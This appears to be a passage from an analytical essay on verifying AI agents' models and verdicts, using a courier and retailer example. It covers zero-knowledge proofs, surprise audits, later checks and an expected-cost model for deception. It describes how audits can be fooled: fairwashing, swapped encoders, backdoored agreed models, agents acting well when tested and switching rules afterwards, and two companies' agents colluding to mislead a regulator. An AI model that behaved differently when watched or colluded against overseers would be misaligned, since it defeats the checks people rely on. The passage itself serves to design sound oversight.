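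Anchuri and colleagues mention fairwashing, in which a company shows auditors an unbiased model but uses a biased one for its customers. The courier's trick with the public encoder is the same, and a proof prevents it only if it covers real parcels as well as test items. The guarantee also weakens as the two models become more alike, so it may not cover a copy of the agreed encoder that differs only for one customer's parcels. If the agreed model itself contains the backdoor, the proof will not detect it, because it shows only that the agreed model ran.

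A proof can also tie a term's vector to the model's calculations. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) gives every word in a model's vocabulary a public fingerprint and proves that the model started from the matching vectors. The courier then couldn't show the retailer one vector for "delivered" and calculate with another. But this constrains only the model's first step, and the later layers determine what the model does with the word.

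It is therefore better to prove the whole decision, from the parcel's record to the verdict. Once the retailer can do that, it can test the committed model's verdicts directly. But a proof of computation cannot establish that the record is true. If the driver enters "customer signed" for a parcel left on the doorstep, the verdict can be false even though the proof is valid.

### Surprise tests and later checks

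If the retailer chooses the test items, the courier can't prepare vectors for a known list, but it can still submit another encoder's vectors, because that encoder can embed any new item. Unexpected items are more useful against an encoder trained to place particular terms correctly, since the training may not have covered related terms or unusual contexts, but they are of little use against a well-hidden backdoor.

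Tests of verdicts are harder to fake than tests of vectors, because a false verdict commits the agent to a specific answer on a specific case. But an agent could give the agreed answers during the test and apply its own rule afterwards. Schoenegger and colleagues, whose certification procedure assumes honest verdicts, suggest auditing at random times and holding back some test cases. This works only if the agent can't tell an audit from ordinary work, so the test parcels must look like real ones and arrive through the same channel.

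Checking real decisions afterwards avoids this problem, because the retailer examines the conduct it cares about. Suppose it contacts the customers for a random 2% of parcels. If the courier has wrongly claimed payment for 100 parcels, there is about a 13% chance that the sample includes none of them. For 300 parcels, the chance is 0.2%. The retailer needn't prove that the courier intended to deceive, since the contract can require repayment for any verdict that contradicts the agreed cases.

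Later checks work only if the retailer has independent facts, such as the customer's account, and acts before the harm is irreversible. It can recover a payment for a parcel, but if an agent shares medical records because it doesn't count them as "personal data", discovering this a month later won't make them private again.

### Who gains, and when being caught costs more

Schoenegger and colleagues doubt that current agents could cheat their procedure, because an agent would have to recognise the test, foresee its consequences, deceive consistently and later switch back. Evidence from simulations is mixed. *CONSCIENTIA* (2026) found only limited strategic adaptation among language-model agents in a simulated New York, while *Even More Deception* (2026) found that agents in a game of hidden roles changed their strategies when they had different objectives. But a company with a financial motive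 to cheat can do so without any planning by the agent, by connecting one model for the test and another for daily work.

Researchers who study strategic behaviour usually assume that people and agents weigh the gain from a false submission against its downsides. In the model used by *Partial Fairness Awareness* (2026), an agent alters the information it submits to raise its chance of a favourable decision, until further changes are no longer worth making. *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents* (2026) applies similar reasoning to agents that train a model together. An agent can exaggerate the updates it sends, which are also vectors, to pull the shared model towards its own data, and the paper designs incentives that make honesty the better choice.

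The same calculation works for the courier. Let G be the gain from faking agreement, p the probability of being caught, L the penalty and c the cost of the deception. If the courier keeps G only when it isn't caught, faking pays when

(1 − p)G − pL > c

Suppose the courier could claim an extra $4 on each of 6,000 parcels, so G is $24,000, and the deception costs almost nothing. The penalty must then exceed these amounts to make faking unprofitable:

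| Probability of being caught | Penalty needed, in addition to losing the gain |
|---|---|
| 90% | $2,667 |
| 50% | $24,000 |
| 10% | $216,000 |
| 1% | $2,376,000 |

A geometric test barely raises p, whereas checking 2% of the parcels would make detection nearly certain at this scale. L also includes lost future business, so a courier with a long contract has more to lose than one that expects a single deal. An anonymous agent that can return under a new name has hardly anything to lose, so the other side should ask for a deposit or delay payment until the checks are complete.

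Two agents working for the same company gain little from deceiving each other, so comparing their embeddings is a reasonable way to notice when an update has changed one of them.

The incentives differ when the agents have to satisfy a third party. Two companies that exchange customer data might both profit if a regulator believes that their agents define "personal data" as the law does. Neither company has a reason to expose the other, and their agents may agree on a definition that is narrower than the law's. The regulator would have to choose the test cases itself and compare the agents' verdicts with the law.
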